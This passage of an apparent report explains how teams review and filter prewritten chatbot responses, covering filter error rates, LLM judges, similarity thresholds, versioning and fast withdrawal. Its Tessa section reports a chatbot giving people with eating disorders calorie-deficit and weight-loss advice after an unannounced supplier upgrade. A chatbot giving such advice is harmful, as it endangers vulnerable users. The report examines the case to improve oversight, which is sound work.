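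Two findings support separate passes, in which a reviewer makes only one of the three checks at a time. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* explains that people looking for several kinds of target tend to favour the more common kind. A reviewer who keeps finding unsupported claims may therefore overlook a rare insult. Hosking and colleagues found that one judgement can influence another. Their crowd workers rated responses as less factual when they were paired with the wrong request, although that doesn't make a statement false.

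Neither study tested whether separate passes catch more faults in chatbot responses. Three passes at one minute each would take two reviewers 300 hours for the whole batch, instead of 100. Limiting separate passes to the 300 responses that could do the most harm would add only 20 hours. Giving each reviewer a different check would save time, but only one person would then check each response for each kind of fault.

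## Comparing human review with automated filters and combining the two

An automated filter can read a batch of 3,000 responses without getting tired, and it usually costs much less than two reviewers. Filters make mistakes, but so do the people whose verdicts researchers use to grade them, so when a filter and a person disagree, the person isn't always right.

### How the filters work

The main types of automated filter need different inputs and fail in different ways.

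| Filter | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | The response | Any banned words it contains | Flags "breaststroke" because of its first six letters, and passes "Even you could manage the shallow end" |
| Offence classifier | The response, ideally with the user's message | A score for each kind of offence | Flags harmless mentions of groups that people often insult |
| Support checker | A claim and the source text | Whether the text supports the claim | Flags polite remarks that need no support |
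| Consistency check | Several answers from the model to the same question | How far the answers agree | Passes a mistake that the model makes every time |
| LLM judge with search | The response, written rules and web access | A verdict on each claim, with reasons and links | Trusts an outdated page |

An offence classifier is a model trained on texts that people labelled as offensive or harmless. A support checker is trained on pairs of texts in which the first either does or doesn't support the second.

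A consistency check can catch invented details because they tend to vary between attempts. If a model makes up the swimming pool's phone number, ten attempts may produce ten different numbers. But if it learned an old opening time from the web, it may repeat that time in all ten.

An LLM judge can also work without search, comparing a response with its source text or assessing its tone.

### Offensive content

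For the first Alexa Prize, in 2017, Amazon's engineers tried to filter offensive responses with word lists. A broad list flagged too many harmless responses, and a carefully chosen list missed too many offensive ones. They then trained classifiers on labelled examples. At best, the classifiers caught 90% of profanity, 70% of racially offensive responses and only 40% of insults. The insult classifier still had a reported accuracy of 93%, which is possible because most responses contain no insults.

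*Viola* replaced Amazon's offence classifier with a new one and ran it on both the user's message and the chatbot's possible responses. It also filtered out claims that only a person could make, such as "I just got back from getting groceries for dinner". That filter compared responses with example sentences, and a change in punctuation could affect whether a response was removed.

Newer filters use language models. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared several of these models with people at judging whether videos were suitable for advertisers. The people were more accurate, especially in nuanced cases. Small models did about as well as large ones and cost much less. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) tested language models on hate speech, stereotypes and other harmful text, and also found weaknesses. Neither study used the latest models, and judging videos for advertisers is a different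 task from reviewing chatbot responses.

According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), audits of several language models found that their moderation systems were more likely to wrongly flag content about identity. Counting rejections by subject will show this tendency in both filters and reviewers.

It's hard to say whether models now do this check better than reviewers, because the right answer depends on whose reaction counts. A model trained on labels from mostly White raters might learn to pass the cheerful reply about the "lynching tree", and it would then score well on a test labeled by the same raters. For now, filters are most useful for profanity and known slurs, while people should read responses whose effect depends on the user's situation.

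### Hallucination

Support staff at AFAS, a Dutch software company, check a chatbot's draft answers to customers' questions. In *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?*, Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi (2024) tried to automate this check with hand-built rules because they considered LLM judges too slow, expensive and inconsistent. The rules gave an answer the lowest score, 1, if it named a button or menu item missing from the help documents the chatbot had retrieved, and the highest, 5, if it contained instructions that closely matched a guide in those documents. Simpler features of the text determined the scores in between.

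Staff rated the answers on the same scale, from 1 (very untrue) to 5 (very true). The rules gave the lowest rating to 55% of the answers that staff had rated 1, and to 12% of those that staff had rated 5. They were much worse at identifying answers that were safe to send, giving the highest rating to 26% of the answers that staff had rated 5 but also to 18% of those that staff had rated 1.

Lassche and colleagues estimated that recognising 26% of the best answers could save about 15,000 hours of work a year. Sending customers every answer with a top score would also send them nearly a fifth of the worst ones. These shares are rough, since the published percentages would fit a group of only 11 answers that staff had rated 1. The rules covered only yes-or-no questions and requests for instructions.

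Language models can compare meanings, which fixed rules can't. Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *HalluDetect*, used one to check a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on their legal rights. HalluDetect works in four steps:

1. It retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot did and summarises the earlier conversation.
2. It lists the statements in the response that this material doesn't support.
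3. It rates the seriousness of each statement from 1 to 5.
4. It reports only those rated 4 or 5, so an unsupported phone number stays on the list and "feel free to ask" drops off.

The researchers compared HalluDetect with two existing support checkers on 115 conversations. In the table, precision is the share of a filter's flags that were correct.

| Filter | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
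| HHEM 2.1 | 98% | 28% |
| LettuceDetect | 97% | 31% |
| HalluDetect, using GPT-4o mini | 94% | 54% |
| HalluDetect, using Llama 3.1 | 81% | 55% |

The conversations had about seven turns and four hallucinations each, so even HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini raised roughly three false flags per conversation. It once flagged an email address that the user had supplied, and once passed a false address for an airline's office because the sentence sounded natural. Its true catch rate may be lower than the table suggests, because the annotators used HalluDetect itself when labelling the conversations, which would have made its misses easy to overlook.

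An automated judge's performance depends heavily on the model and its instructions. Shin and colleagues tested 17 models on their 410 claims about customer conversations. They scored each model by F1, which combines catch rate and precision and equals 1 only if both are perfect. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 0.86, when its instructions included the three-part guideline written for human annotators. The same guideline lowered Claude Sonnet 3.7's score from 0.83 to 0.73, so a team can't assume that rules that help its reviewers will also help its automated judge. GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, never scored above 0.50 and did worse when told to reason first. The 410 claims left out cases that people couldn't agree on, so a real batch would be harder.

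Some tests measure agreement with another model. For *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 labelled responses from several chatbots and wrote additional faulty responses. When the same version of GPT-4 later acted as a judge, it agreed with only 80% of the labels in the test. One likely reason is that GPT-4 had a sound response for comparison when it did the labelling. A team can also give its judge a response for comparison, using one that reviewers have already approved for a similar situation.

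The rheumatology study by Wilhelmi and colleagues shows how much a judge's performance can vary between questions. Its LLM judge rated all 6,291 chatbot answers, and the researchers compared its ratings with those of two physicians on a sample of 100. The table gives the agreement as Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for ratings on a scale.

| What the judge rated | Agreement with physician 1 | Agreement with physician 2 |
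|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Completeness | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Readiness for patients | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Agreement with the guideline | 0.38 | Not compared |

The last row is the closest to a check for hallucination. Only one physician's ratings were available for it, so readers can't tell from the 0.38 whether the judge or the physician was right more often. The researchers had also used physicians' ratings of the 100 answers to refine the judge's instructions, so its agreement with physicians may be lower on new answers than in the table.

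The high agreement on safety offers limited reassurance because nearly all the answers were safe, so a random sample of 100 contains too few unsafe ones to show how many the judge missed. The judge's ratings are also hard to reconcile with each other. It classed 6% of the answers, or about 377, as incorrect, a rating reserved for major errors that could cause harm, but it flagged only 11 as unsafe.

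These studies show that LLM judges can catch many hallucinations, though often with many false alarms. None of the studies tested a judge and an ordinary reviewer on the same responses against independently established answers, so they don't show whether a judge does better. Current models are stronger than the ones in these tests and would probably do better.

### Factual accuracy

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) directly compared an AI rater with 475 paid online workers at judging factual accuracy, and the AI rater was more accurate. The test used 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and reached a verdict. It repeated this 50 times per sentence, and its most common verdict counted. The workers could also search the web, but the researchers hadn't selected them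 for fact-checking skill. Verdicts from high-quality human raters served as the correct answers.

| Who gave the verdict | Correct |
|---|---|
| One worker | 75.1% |
| A majority of several workers | 80.6% |
| The AI rater | 87.7% |
| The AI rater when confident, otherwise a majority of workers | 89.3% |
| The same, with workers seeing the AI rater's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Part of the gap came from inexperience. In a later round, individual workers from the same pool got 82.7% right without help.

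Specialists can also do badly. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked AI-written research reports in fields where they had published. The claims they checked included 143 hidden tests with known answers. The researchers had put errors into 120 of these, and the other 23 were sound. The specialists judged 87 correctly, or 60.8%, while marking every test claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. Even if they wrongly rejected all 23 sound claims, their 56 mistakes must include at least 33 planted errors that they accepted.

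An LLM judge's accuracy depends as much on how it searches as on which model it uses. SAFE, a fact-checking program from Google DeepMind, splits a response into single facts, searches Google for each one and judges it from the short extracts in the search results. SAFE correctly judged 55.9% of 621 claims from the research reports. It failed to confirm 59% of the supported claims, often because the extracts didn't contain the evidence. SAFE would probably do better on a chatbot's simple facts, which are closer to what its developers designed it for.

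Huang and colleagues' program, DeepFact-Eval, looks at whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. It was right 83.4% of the time with GPT-4.1, which SAFE also used in this test, and 87.2% of the time with GPT-5. The GPT-5 results imply a catch rate of about 80% and a false alarm rate of about 8%. But DeepFact-Eval may have had an advantage, because the specialists had consulted its verdicts when they settled the final labels.

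Flawed human labels can make a program look less accurate than it is. Huang and colleagues re-examined claims from two older collections where the program DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels. They attributed many of the disagreements to poor or ambiguous labels, and their estimate of the program's accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% in one collection and from 82.0% to 93.0% in the other. But an audit of disagreements can only raise a program's score, because it leaves out the claims on which the program and the label are both wrong.

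Experts also disagree with each other. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checked claims in AI news reporting, and their agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge agreed moderately well with the final labels but tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted.

A current model with web search will probably do better than an ordinary reviewer, and may do better than a hurried specialist, on facts that anyone can look up. It has no such advantage on facts that aren't online, such as a new price that a swimming pool hasn't yet put on its website.

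### Four policies for the same batch

A team with both a reviewer and a filter has to decide which responses each one checks. Suppose the filter flags 90% of faulty responses and 5% of sound ones. In the illustrative batch of 3,000 responses, it flags 81 of the 90 faulty ones and about 146 of the 2,910 sound ones, or about 227 in total. Suppose also that the reviewer spends one minute on each response and catches 80% of the faults in the responses they read.

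| Policy | Hours of reading | Faults left | Sound responses lost to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything | 50 | 18 | 0 |
| The person reads only the flagged responses | 3.8 | 25 | 0 |
| The team discards the flagged responses unread | 0 | 9 | 146 |
| The team discards the flagged responses, and the person reads the rest | 46 | About 2 | 146 |

The table leaves out sound responses that the reviewer rejects by mistake.

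Having a reviewer read only the flagged responses leaves more faults than discarding all of them. The filter misses nine faults and catches 81, but the reviewer approves 16 of those 81, so 25 faults remain instead of nine. About 10% of the flagged responses that the reviewer approves are faulty, compared with 3% of the original batch. Reviewers should therefore have to cite evidence before approving a flagged response.

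The last policy leaves the fewest faults but saves only four hours compared with reading everything. The low number of faults also depends on the filter and the reviewer missing different ones. If the nine faults the filter misses are all hard ones, and the reviewer catches only 20% of those, about seven will remain. The reviewer would also see only one fault in roughly 300 responses, and people may miss a larger share of faults when faults are that rare.

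The results depend on the filter's quality. If a filter matched the 80% catch rate and 8% false alarm rate that DeepFact-Eval achieved on research reports, discarding the flagged responses unread would leave 18 faults, the same number that one person reading everything would miss. It would also remove about 233 sound responses.

### Replacing what the filter discards

When a filter wrongly flags a response during live generation, the user can be left without an answer. A false alarm before release does much less harm, because the model can write another response in seconds. It is therefore reasonable to discard flagged responses without reading them, even where a moderator would have to read a similar post written by a person.

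The replacements need the same checks. If 3% of the 227 new responses are faulty, adding them unchecked brings in about seven faulty responses, on top of the nine the filter already missed. Filtering them first leaves fewer than one of the seven on average, but it also flags about 17 of the new responses, which then need replacing.

Some questions produce faulty responses far more often than others, usually because the source text doesn't answer them. If half of the model's attempts at such a question are faulty, about 9.5% of the attempts that pass the same filter will still be faulty, compared with 0.3% when only 3% of attempts are faulty. Retrying until an attempt passes also favours the kinds of fault that the filter can't detect. After two failures, the team should stop generating and have a person look at the source text.

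### Setting the threshold

Most filters return a score, and the team chooses the threshold above which the filter flags a response. A lower threshold catches more faults but also flags more acceptable responses. The figures below show what this trade-off might be for one filter if the team discards everything it flags.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Faults left | Sound responses lost |
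|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 15% | 3 | 437 |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 9 | 146 |
| High | 70% | 1% | 27 | 29 |

The best threshold depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) uses this approach to decide when a language model should pass a moderation case to a person, weighing the cost of a wrong verdict against the cost of human review. For a filter that discards responses, the rule is:

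**discard if the probability of a fault > cost of a replacement ÷ cost of a missed fault**

If replacing a response costs the swimming pool 50p and a wrong price costs £20 in refunds and staff time, the pool should discard any response with more than a 2.5% chance of giving a wrong price. A dull joke costs almost nothing, so the threshold for dull jokes can be much higher. The team should set a separate threshold for each type of fault.

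The rule requires the actual probability that a response is faulty, and a filter's score may not match it. To check, the team can take labelled responses that scored about 0.8 and count how many are faulty. If only 30% are, the team should treat a score of 0.8 as a 30% chance of a fault.

Jain and colleagues used agreement between the AI rater's 50 attempts at rating a sentence as its confidence. When 62% or fewer of the attempts agreed, they used the workers' majority verdict instead. This happened for 280 of the 1,918 sentences, on which the workers' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%. The AI rater decided the other 1,638 alone, and the published figures imply that it got about 125 of them wrong. High confidence therefore doesn't justify skipping human review of a response that could hurt someone.

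The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the sentences they were testing, so it may help less on new ones. A team should choose its threshold with one set of labelled responses and measure the results on another.

### Correcting the filter's count with a small sample

The filter's flags are a poor estimate of how many faults the batch contains. It flagged 227 responses, or about 7.6%, when only 3% were faulty. If the team knows the filter's error rates, it can correct the figure:

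**prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)**

Before rounding, the filter flagged 7.55%, so the estimate is (7.55% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 3%. But a small error in the false alarm rate changes the result a lot. If the rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would give an estimate of 1.8%.

It is safer to have a careful person read a random sample from each group. Suppose they read 100 of the 227 flagged responses and find 36 faults, which suggests about 82 in that whole group. They then read 300 of the 2,773 unflagged responses and find one fault, which suggests about nine in the whole group. The estimated total is 91, close to the true total of 90.

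This method requires reading 400 responses, and its margin of error is about half that of reading 400 drawn at random from the whole batch. The estimate for the unflagged group is still imprecise, because one fault in a sample of 300 is consistent with up to about 44 faults among the 2,773 responses.

The person who labels the sample can also be wrong. When their verdict differs from the filter's, a second person should look at the evidence without knowing which verdict came from the software. The second person should also recheck a few responses on which the first person and the filter agreed, to catch mistakes that both made.

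### What to show the reviewer

A filter's output can help reviewers or mislead them. Jain and colleagues tried nine ways of showing the AI rater's work to workers judging the sentences on which it was least confident. Showing the search results and selected quotations without the reasoning or verdict was the most useful. This raised the workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI rater was right, and they did no worse than without help when it was wrong. Adding the verdict and reasoning helped more when the AI rater was right but made the workers significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

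In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right but did not rise significantly on those it got wrong.

The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study benefited much more, even though they saw verdicts and reasons. After judging the claims alone, they reviewed the work of three increasingly strong AI checkers, one after another. Their score on the test claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. The published percentages for the first of these rounds correspond to the following counts:

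| Before the specialists saw the AI's verdict | Claims | Specialists right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists usually adopted the AI's verdict when it was right and kept their own when the AI was wrong. Rereading the claims might explain some of the improvement, but the specialists corrected none of the 16 mistakes that the AI had also made. They resisted bad advice better than the online workers did, possibly because they had already written down their own verdicts and reasons.

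Reviewers should therefore record a verdict before they see the filter's. The software can then show them the evidence, and they can reconsider any response where their verdict differs from the filter's. The team should retest this arrangement as its reviewers gain experience. In Jain and colleagues' final round, the quotations no longer helped the more practised workers, and showing them everything, including the AI rater's confidence, made them less accurate.

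### Cost, speed and consistency as the batch grows

The table below compares costs at three batch sizes. It assumes that reviewers cost $30 an hour and that each response contains one factual claim. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim when it used GPT-4.1 to check claims one at a time, and $0.21 per claim when it checked related claims in groups of ten. HalluDetect used about 9,400 tokens per response, which would cost about $0.02 at the same price per token.

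| Method | 3,000 responses | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, one minute each | $3,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| LLM judge comparing responses with a source text | $60 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| LLM judge with search, claims in groups of ten | $630 | $21,000 | $210,000 |
| LLM judge with search, one claim at a time | $3,480 | $116,000 | $1,160,000 |

The most thorough automated search costs more than two quick human readings, but a person can rarely check a fact in a minute. Jain and colleagues' workers rated 13 to 25 sentences an hour, which at $30 an hour is $1.20 to $2.31 per sentence for each worker. Checking claims in groups makes the software much cheaper than a worker, but it lowered DeepFact-Eval's accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%.

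For 3,000 responses, the cost of two reviewers is small compared with the harm a bad medical answer could do, so there is little reason to replace them. Reviewing a million responses would take them about 33,000 hours, or nearly 20 years of full-time work for one person.

Software is fast mainly because many copies can run at once. Anaokar and colleagues estimated that HalluDetect would need about 23 minutes for a conversation of seven turns, or roughly three minutes per response. At that rate, a single copy would take about 157 hours to check 3,000 responses, compared with 100 hours in total for the two reviewers, but a hundred copies would finish in under two hours.

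A word list always gives the same verdict on the same text, but an LLM judge may not. When Shin and colleagues ran each general-purpose model ten times with the same instructions, its F1 typically varied by 0.01 or 0.02. An overall score can stay steady while verdicts on individual responses change, so the team should store the verdict it acted on. LLM judges also make systematic mistakes. If the instructions wrongly allow free-entry claims, the judge may approve them across a million responses, whereas some reviewers in a large group would probably question them.

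The number of remaining faults also grows with the size of the batch. At the same error rates, discarding flagged responses unread leaves 9 faults among 3,000 responses, 300 among 100,000 and 3,000 among a million. If one person read everything the filter passed in the batch of a million, about 600 faults would remain, but the reading would take 15,400 hours. A team with a batch that large can spend its reading time on the dangerous subjects and use filters and random samples for the rest.

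## Putting approved responses into use and keeping them correct

Even a sound response can do harm if the chatbot gives it to someone who asked a different question. Reviewers can't prevent this by themselves, because software picks the response during the conversation.

### Matching a message to a stored question

A common way to pick the response is to compare meanings:

1. Before launch, an embedding model turns each question in the approved set into a list of numbers. Questions with similar meanings get similar lists.
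2. When a user writes something, the same model turns the message into a list.
3. The software finds the stored question with the most similar list.
4. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the user gets the response stored with that question. Otherwise, the user gets the fallback.

The usual measure is cosine similarity:

**similarity = (A · B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)**

To calculate A · B, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The highest possible similarity is 1.

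Suppose the swimming pool refunds people who cancel a class before it starts, but not afterwards. Its approved set contains the question "Can I get a refund if I cancel before the class starts?" and the response "Yes, we'll refund the full price." The stored question's list is (4, 3). Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

| User's message | List | Calculation | Similarity | Correct answer |
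|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I get a refund if I cancel after the class starts?" | (3, 4) | (4×3 + 3×4) ÷ (5×5) | 0.96 | No |
| "I can't make aqua aerobics tomorrow. Do I get my money back?" | (5, 0) | (4×5 + 3×0) ÷ (5×5) | 0.80 | Yes |

No threshold gives both users the right answer. At 0.75, both are told "Yes", which is wrong for the person cancelling late. Raising the threshold to 0.90 makes things worse, because the late canceller still gets the wrong answer and the other user now gets the fallback. At 0.98, both get the fallback.

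Adding the question about cancelling late to the pool, with its own response, "No", can solve this. That message then matches its own entry with a score of 1.00. The message about aqua aerobics is still closer to the original question (0.80) than to the new one (0.60), so a threshold of 0.75 now works for both messages.

Stating the condition in the response also helps, as in "We'll refund the full price if you cancel before the class starts, but not after that." This is correct for both users, even if the software confuses their questions. For every response that begins with "yes" or "no", a reviewer can write the most similar question with the opposite answer and test which response the software gives.

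### How often the match is wrong

Most of the evidence comes from semantic caching, in which a service saves money by reusing a language model's earlier answer when a new question has a similar meaning. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) tested this on 60,000 chat messages and 150,000 search queries. The percentages below are shares of all messages or queries.

| Threshold | Chat: reused an answer | Chat: wrong match | Search: reused an answer | Search: wrong match |
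|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

The test overstated the error rates at the strict thresholds because it counted a match as wrong whenever its labels put the two questions in different groups, and some of those questions differed only in word order. After one person checked a sample, the researchers estimated that 82% of the supposedly wrong chat matches and 88% of the supposedly wrong search matches at 0.97 or above were acceptable. Counting those as correct would cut the errors at 0.97 to about 0.9% of chat messages and 0.6% of search queries. These figures are rough because only one person did the checking.

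A financial services chatbot described on InfoQ, a software news site, mistakenly gave instructions for cancelling automatic payments to a customer who wrote "I don't want this business account anymore". The chatbot's engineers tested seven embedding models on 1,000 variations of 100 banking questions.

| Setup | Queries that got a wrong stored answer |
|---|---|
| Empty store that grew with use, threshold of 0.7 | 19.3–99.0% |
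| The same, with a threshold tuned for each model | 13.4–27.2% |
| Store filled beforehand with the 100 questions and 300 similar ones | 5.8–18.3% |
| The same, after filtering out very short, vague or misspelt queries | 3.8–9.2% |

An approved set is like the third setup because the team fills it before the first user arrives. Adding 300 similar questions is like the pool's solution for late cancellations. The remaining errors included matching "Can I skip my loan payment this month" to "What happens if I miss a loan payment", although the customer was asking for permission.

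A threshold that works for one chatbot may fail for another. In *Semantic caching best practices*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends 0.95 for medical, legal and financial uses and 0.80 for chatbots that answer common questions. In a test AWS published, the accuracy of reused answers fell only from 92.1% to 87.5% as the threshold dropped from 0.99 to 0.50. The banking engineers' tuned thresholds ranged from 0.70 to 0.93, depending on the model. A team therefore has to set its threshold using its own questions, including near misses.

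Software can also run a second check on the details of a match. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) tested a system on 200 questions, 146 of which should not have reused a stored answer. Some of these named a different thing from the stored question or reversed its meaning with a "not". Matching on similarity alone would have reused an answer for all 146, but the extra checks prevented this every time. The system also correctly reused answers for 47 of the other 54 questions, which were rewordings of stored ones. The researchers expanded all 200 questions from 50 of their own examples, so real users' questions may reveal errors that the test missed.

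A ready-made checker may not help. Xin and Abouelseoud tried a small one on search queries, and it did worse than raising the threshold at five of six settings. After training on labelled matches from the same data, it did better at all six. They also tried requiring both questions to have the same verb, but that rule can't distinguish "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio".

### Lines that clash with each other

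A response that suits the user's message may still contradict something the chatbot said earlier. For example, if a brother and sister sharing a speaker named different favorite Harry Potter books, Chirpy Cardinal could tell each of them, "That's actually my favorite as well!"

Because Chi and colleagues designed supernodes to run in almost any order, a reviewer who reads them one at a time will miss many clashes. But the program can store facts and use them to choose a response. If a user says that their pet has died, the chatbot acknowledges the loss and avoids talking about the pet directly. Developers could store the chatbot's own claims in the same way, and block the Harry Potter line once the chatbot has named a favourite.

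Contradictory advice matters more than contradictory tastes. "You can cancel up to an hour before" and "You must cancel the day before" may each be true of a different class, but someone who reads both in one conversation won't know which applies to their class.

Reviewers cannot read every combination of responses, since a set of 3,000 has about nine million ordered pairs, which would take 75,000 hours to read at half a minute each. Labeling responses by subject is more practical, because reviewers can then read all the lines about cancellation, or about the chatbot's tastes, in one sitting. They can check such lines against a one-page list of facts about the chatbot. The team can also read full transcripts of 100 conversations in which a model plays the user.

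### Text that bypasses review

A chatbot with a set of approved responses may also send text that nobody has reviewed. In Chirpy Cardinal, a model usually wrote one reply live after the prepared questions about a specific thing, and also when a user said something unexpected. Other sentences included news, basketball results or facts from a database. For some users, ChatGPT rephrased a news story and added a one-sentence opinion, which reviewers couldn't approve in advance because the story hadn't happened yet.

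The team should list every part of the program that can send text and note who reviews it. A final check can then block any outgoing message that isn't in the approved set. For a template, the check confirms that the fixed words match the approved template and that whatever fills the gap is on an approved list.

This check also guards against changes by a supplier, which can introduce new text without the team's knowledge.

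### Tessa

The chatbot Tessa delivered a programme to help prevent eating disorders. University researchers developed the programme with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, and ran it on software from a company now called Cass. It had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as body image and exercise. "All of the responses were pre-programmed," Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

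The researchers wrote and revised those conversations, but Chan and colleagues explain that Cass's platform supplied other parts of Tessa, including a crisis module and a function for responding to questions. So even before any upgrade, some of Tessa's responses came from outside the researchers' script.

Tessa's script had faults too. Tessa asked users to list things that made them feel good about themselves, and one replied, "I hate my appearance, my personality sucks". Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The fault seems to have come from a fixed rule, since Tessa had one standard reply to that question. The researchers later added others for users who answered negatively. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* instead cites the exchange as evidence that Tessa was not truly rule-based, because an AI algorithm helped it choose responses.

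In 2022, Cass upgraded Tessa with a question-and-answer feature that could generate new responses. Michiel Rauws, the company's founder, said that NEDA's contract covered the change. But according to Michigan Public, Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said that nobody had told the charity about the changes and that it would have refused them.

That October, NEDA passed on a complaint from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders organisation. Tessa had told Ostroff to eat "healthy snacks" instead of a bag of chips. Cass's founder said this advice came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that the researchers had written it.

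In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. According to Maxwell, it said she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Such diet advice is common but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots. It said the chatbot "may have given information that was harmful and unrelated to the program", Gizmodo reported.

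The evidence consists of screenshots and interviews, so nobody outside the organisations knows how many users received such advice. If the new feature wrote the advice, reviewing the original script could not have prevented it. A check on outgoing messages could have, if NEDA controlled it and Cass's upgrade couldn't switch it off. A contract should also require the supplier to announce changes in advance and let the customer refuse new features. The dispute over the snack advice shows why a team needs a record of who added each response and when.

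### Versions and repeat reviews

Each response should have a number and a version, and each edit should create a new version instead of overwriting the old one. If the conversation log records which version each user received, the pool can find everyone who was told the old £5 price. Once a response's expiry date has passed, the software should send the fallback instead, because staff can easily ignore a reminder.

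Changes elsewhere can make an unchanged response wrong, so the team needs to know what to review after each kind of change.

| What changed | What to review or test |
|---|---|
| A source text | Every response that relies on the changed passage |
| A template | Its completed sentences, or a sample if mistakes would do little harm |
| An entry that fills a gap | Every template that uses the entry |
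| The embedding model or threshold | A fixed set of test messages, including near misses |
| The supplier's software | The same test messages, and any new way for text to reach users |

Changing the embedding model changes every similarity score. One of the models in the banking test needed a threshold of 0.93. At 0.70, which suited another model, it matched 99% of queries to a wrong stored answer. A developer who switched models but kept the old threshold could therefore make the chatbot answer most queries wrongly, even if the stored responses stayed the same.

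### Reading transcripts

Seven reviewers spent up to 60 hours over six months reading Tessa's transcripts, which contained about 52,000 messages from users and 105,000 from the chatbot. Most services with more traffic will have to sample. Each month, the pool could read 200 random exchanges, 100 matches just above the threshold and 100 messages that received the fallback. Only the random exchanges show how often mistakes occur. The matches just above the threshold are the best place to look for wrong matches, and the fallback messages show which questions are missing.

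Reviewing messages that fall just below the similarity threshold can help the approved set answer more users. In *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), Singh, Wang and colleagues at Apple simulated a store of vetted answers with a cautious threshold, which answered only 8.2% of chat messages and 2.2% of search queries. They then added a judge that reviewed near matches after the user had been served. If the judge approved a match, the next person to use similar words got the vetted answer. This raised the shares to 19.4% and 8.6%, assuming the judge made no mistakes.

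Models used as judges sometimes disagree with people. In a test by Singh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people on 99 of 100 borderline pairs. Xin and Abouelseoud used a different model and found only 71% agreement on whether borderline answers could be reused. A team can use a model to suggest new wordings, but a person should approve them.

Incoming messages also change over time. In messages to Comcast's support account on Twitter, the share of borderline matches that were correct rose from 1% in an earlier period to 5.2% in a later one. Training a checker on the earlier messages made it perform worse on the later ones. A simple statistical test on the labels detected the change, but the researchers tried it on only two companies' messages.

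### Withdrawing a response within minutes

Users often find a fault before the team does. A "Report this answer" button should send the team the response's number and version and the preceding conversation. Whoever is on duty can then act without waiting for a reviewer's verdict:

1. Mark the response as withdrawn. The program should check this mark before sending any response, so that the withdrawal takes effect at once.
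2. Keep the stored question and link it to the fallback.
3. Search for other responses that contain the same mistake, and for copies of the withdrawn one.
4. Contact users who received it if they could come to harm or lose money.
5. Have a reviewer correct the response and approve the new version before restoring it.

The second step prevents a new error. If the stored question about cancelling late were deleted from the pool, that message would again match the question about cancelling early, and the chatbot would tell the user "Yes".

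The Apple researchers' system saves a copy of the vetted answer under each new wording of the question. These copies are easy to overlook, and they would stay in use if only the original were deleted. Storing the response's number with each wording, instead of its text, avoids this problem.

This procedure removes a single response, so the rest of the chatbot can keep running. A team can practise by withdrawing a harmless response and timing how long it takes to disappear.

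### When no approved response fits

The best embedding model in the banking test left 224 of 1,000 queries without a stored answer. The table compares three fallbacks for those queries. It assumes that staff spend five minutes on each query, that 5% of live responses are faulty, and that a filter flags 80% of the faulty responses and 5% of the sound ones.

| Fallback | Users who get an answer | Faulty answers | Main cost |
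|---|---|---|---|
| Admit not knowing | 0 | 0 | 224 users leave without an answer |
| Hand over to a person | Up to 224 | Depends on the staff | About 19 hours of work |
| Generate a response and filter it | About 204 | About 2 | Delay, and text that nobody has read |

In this example, the same model gave 38 wrong stored answers, compared with two faulty ones from live generation. A team that loosens its matching to avoid live generation may therefore make the chatbot less accurate. But questions without a stored answer are often unusual, and live responses to them may be faulty more than 5% of the time.

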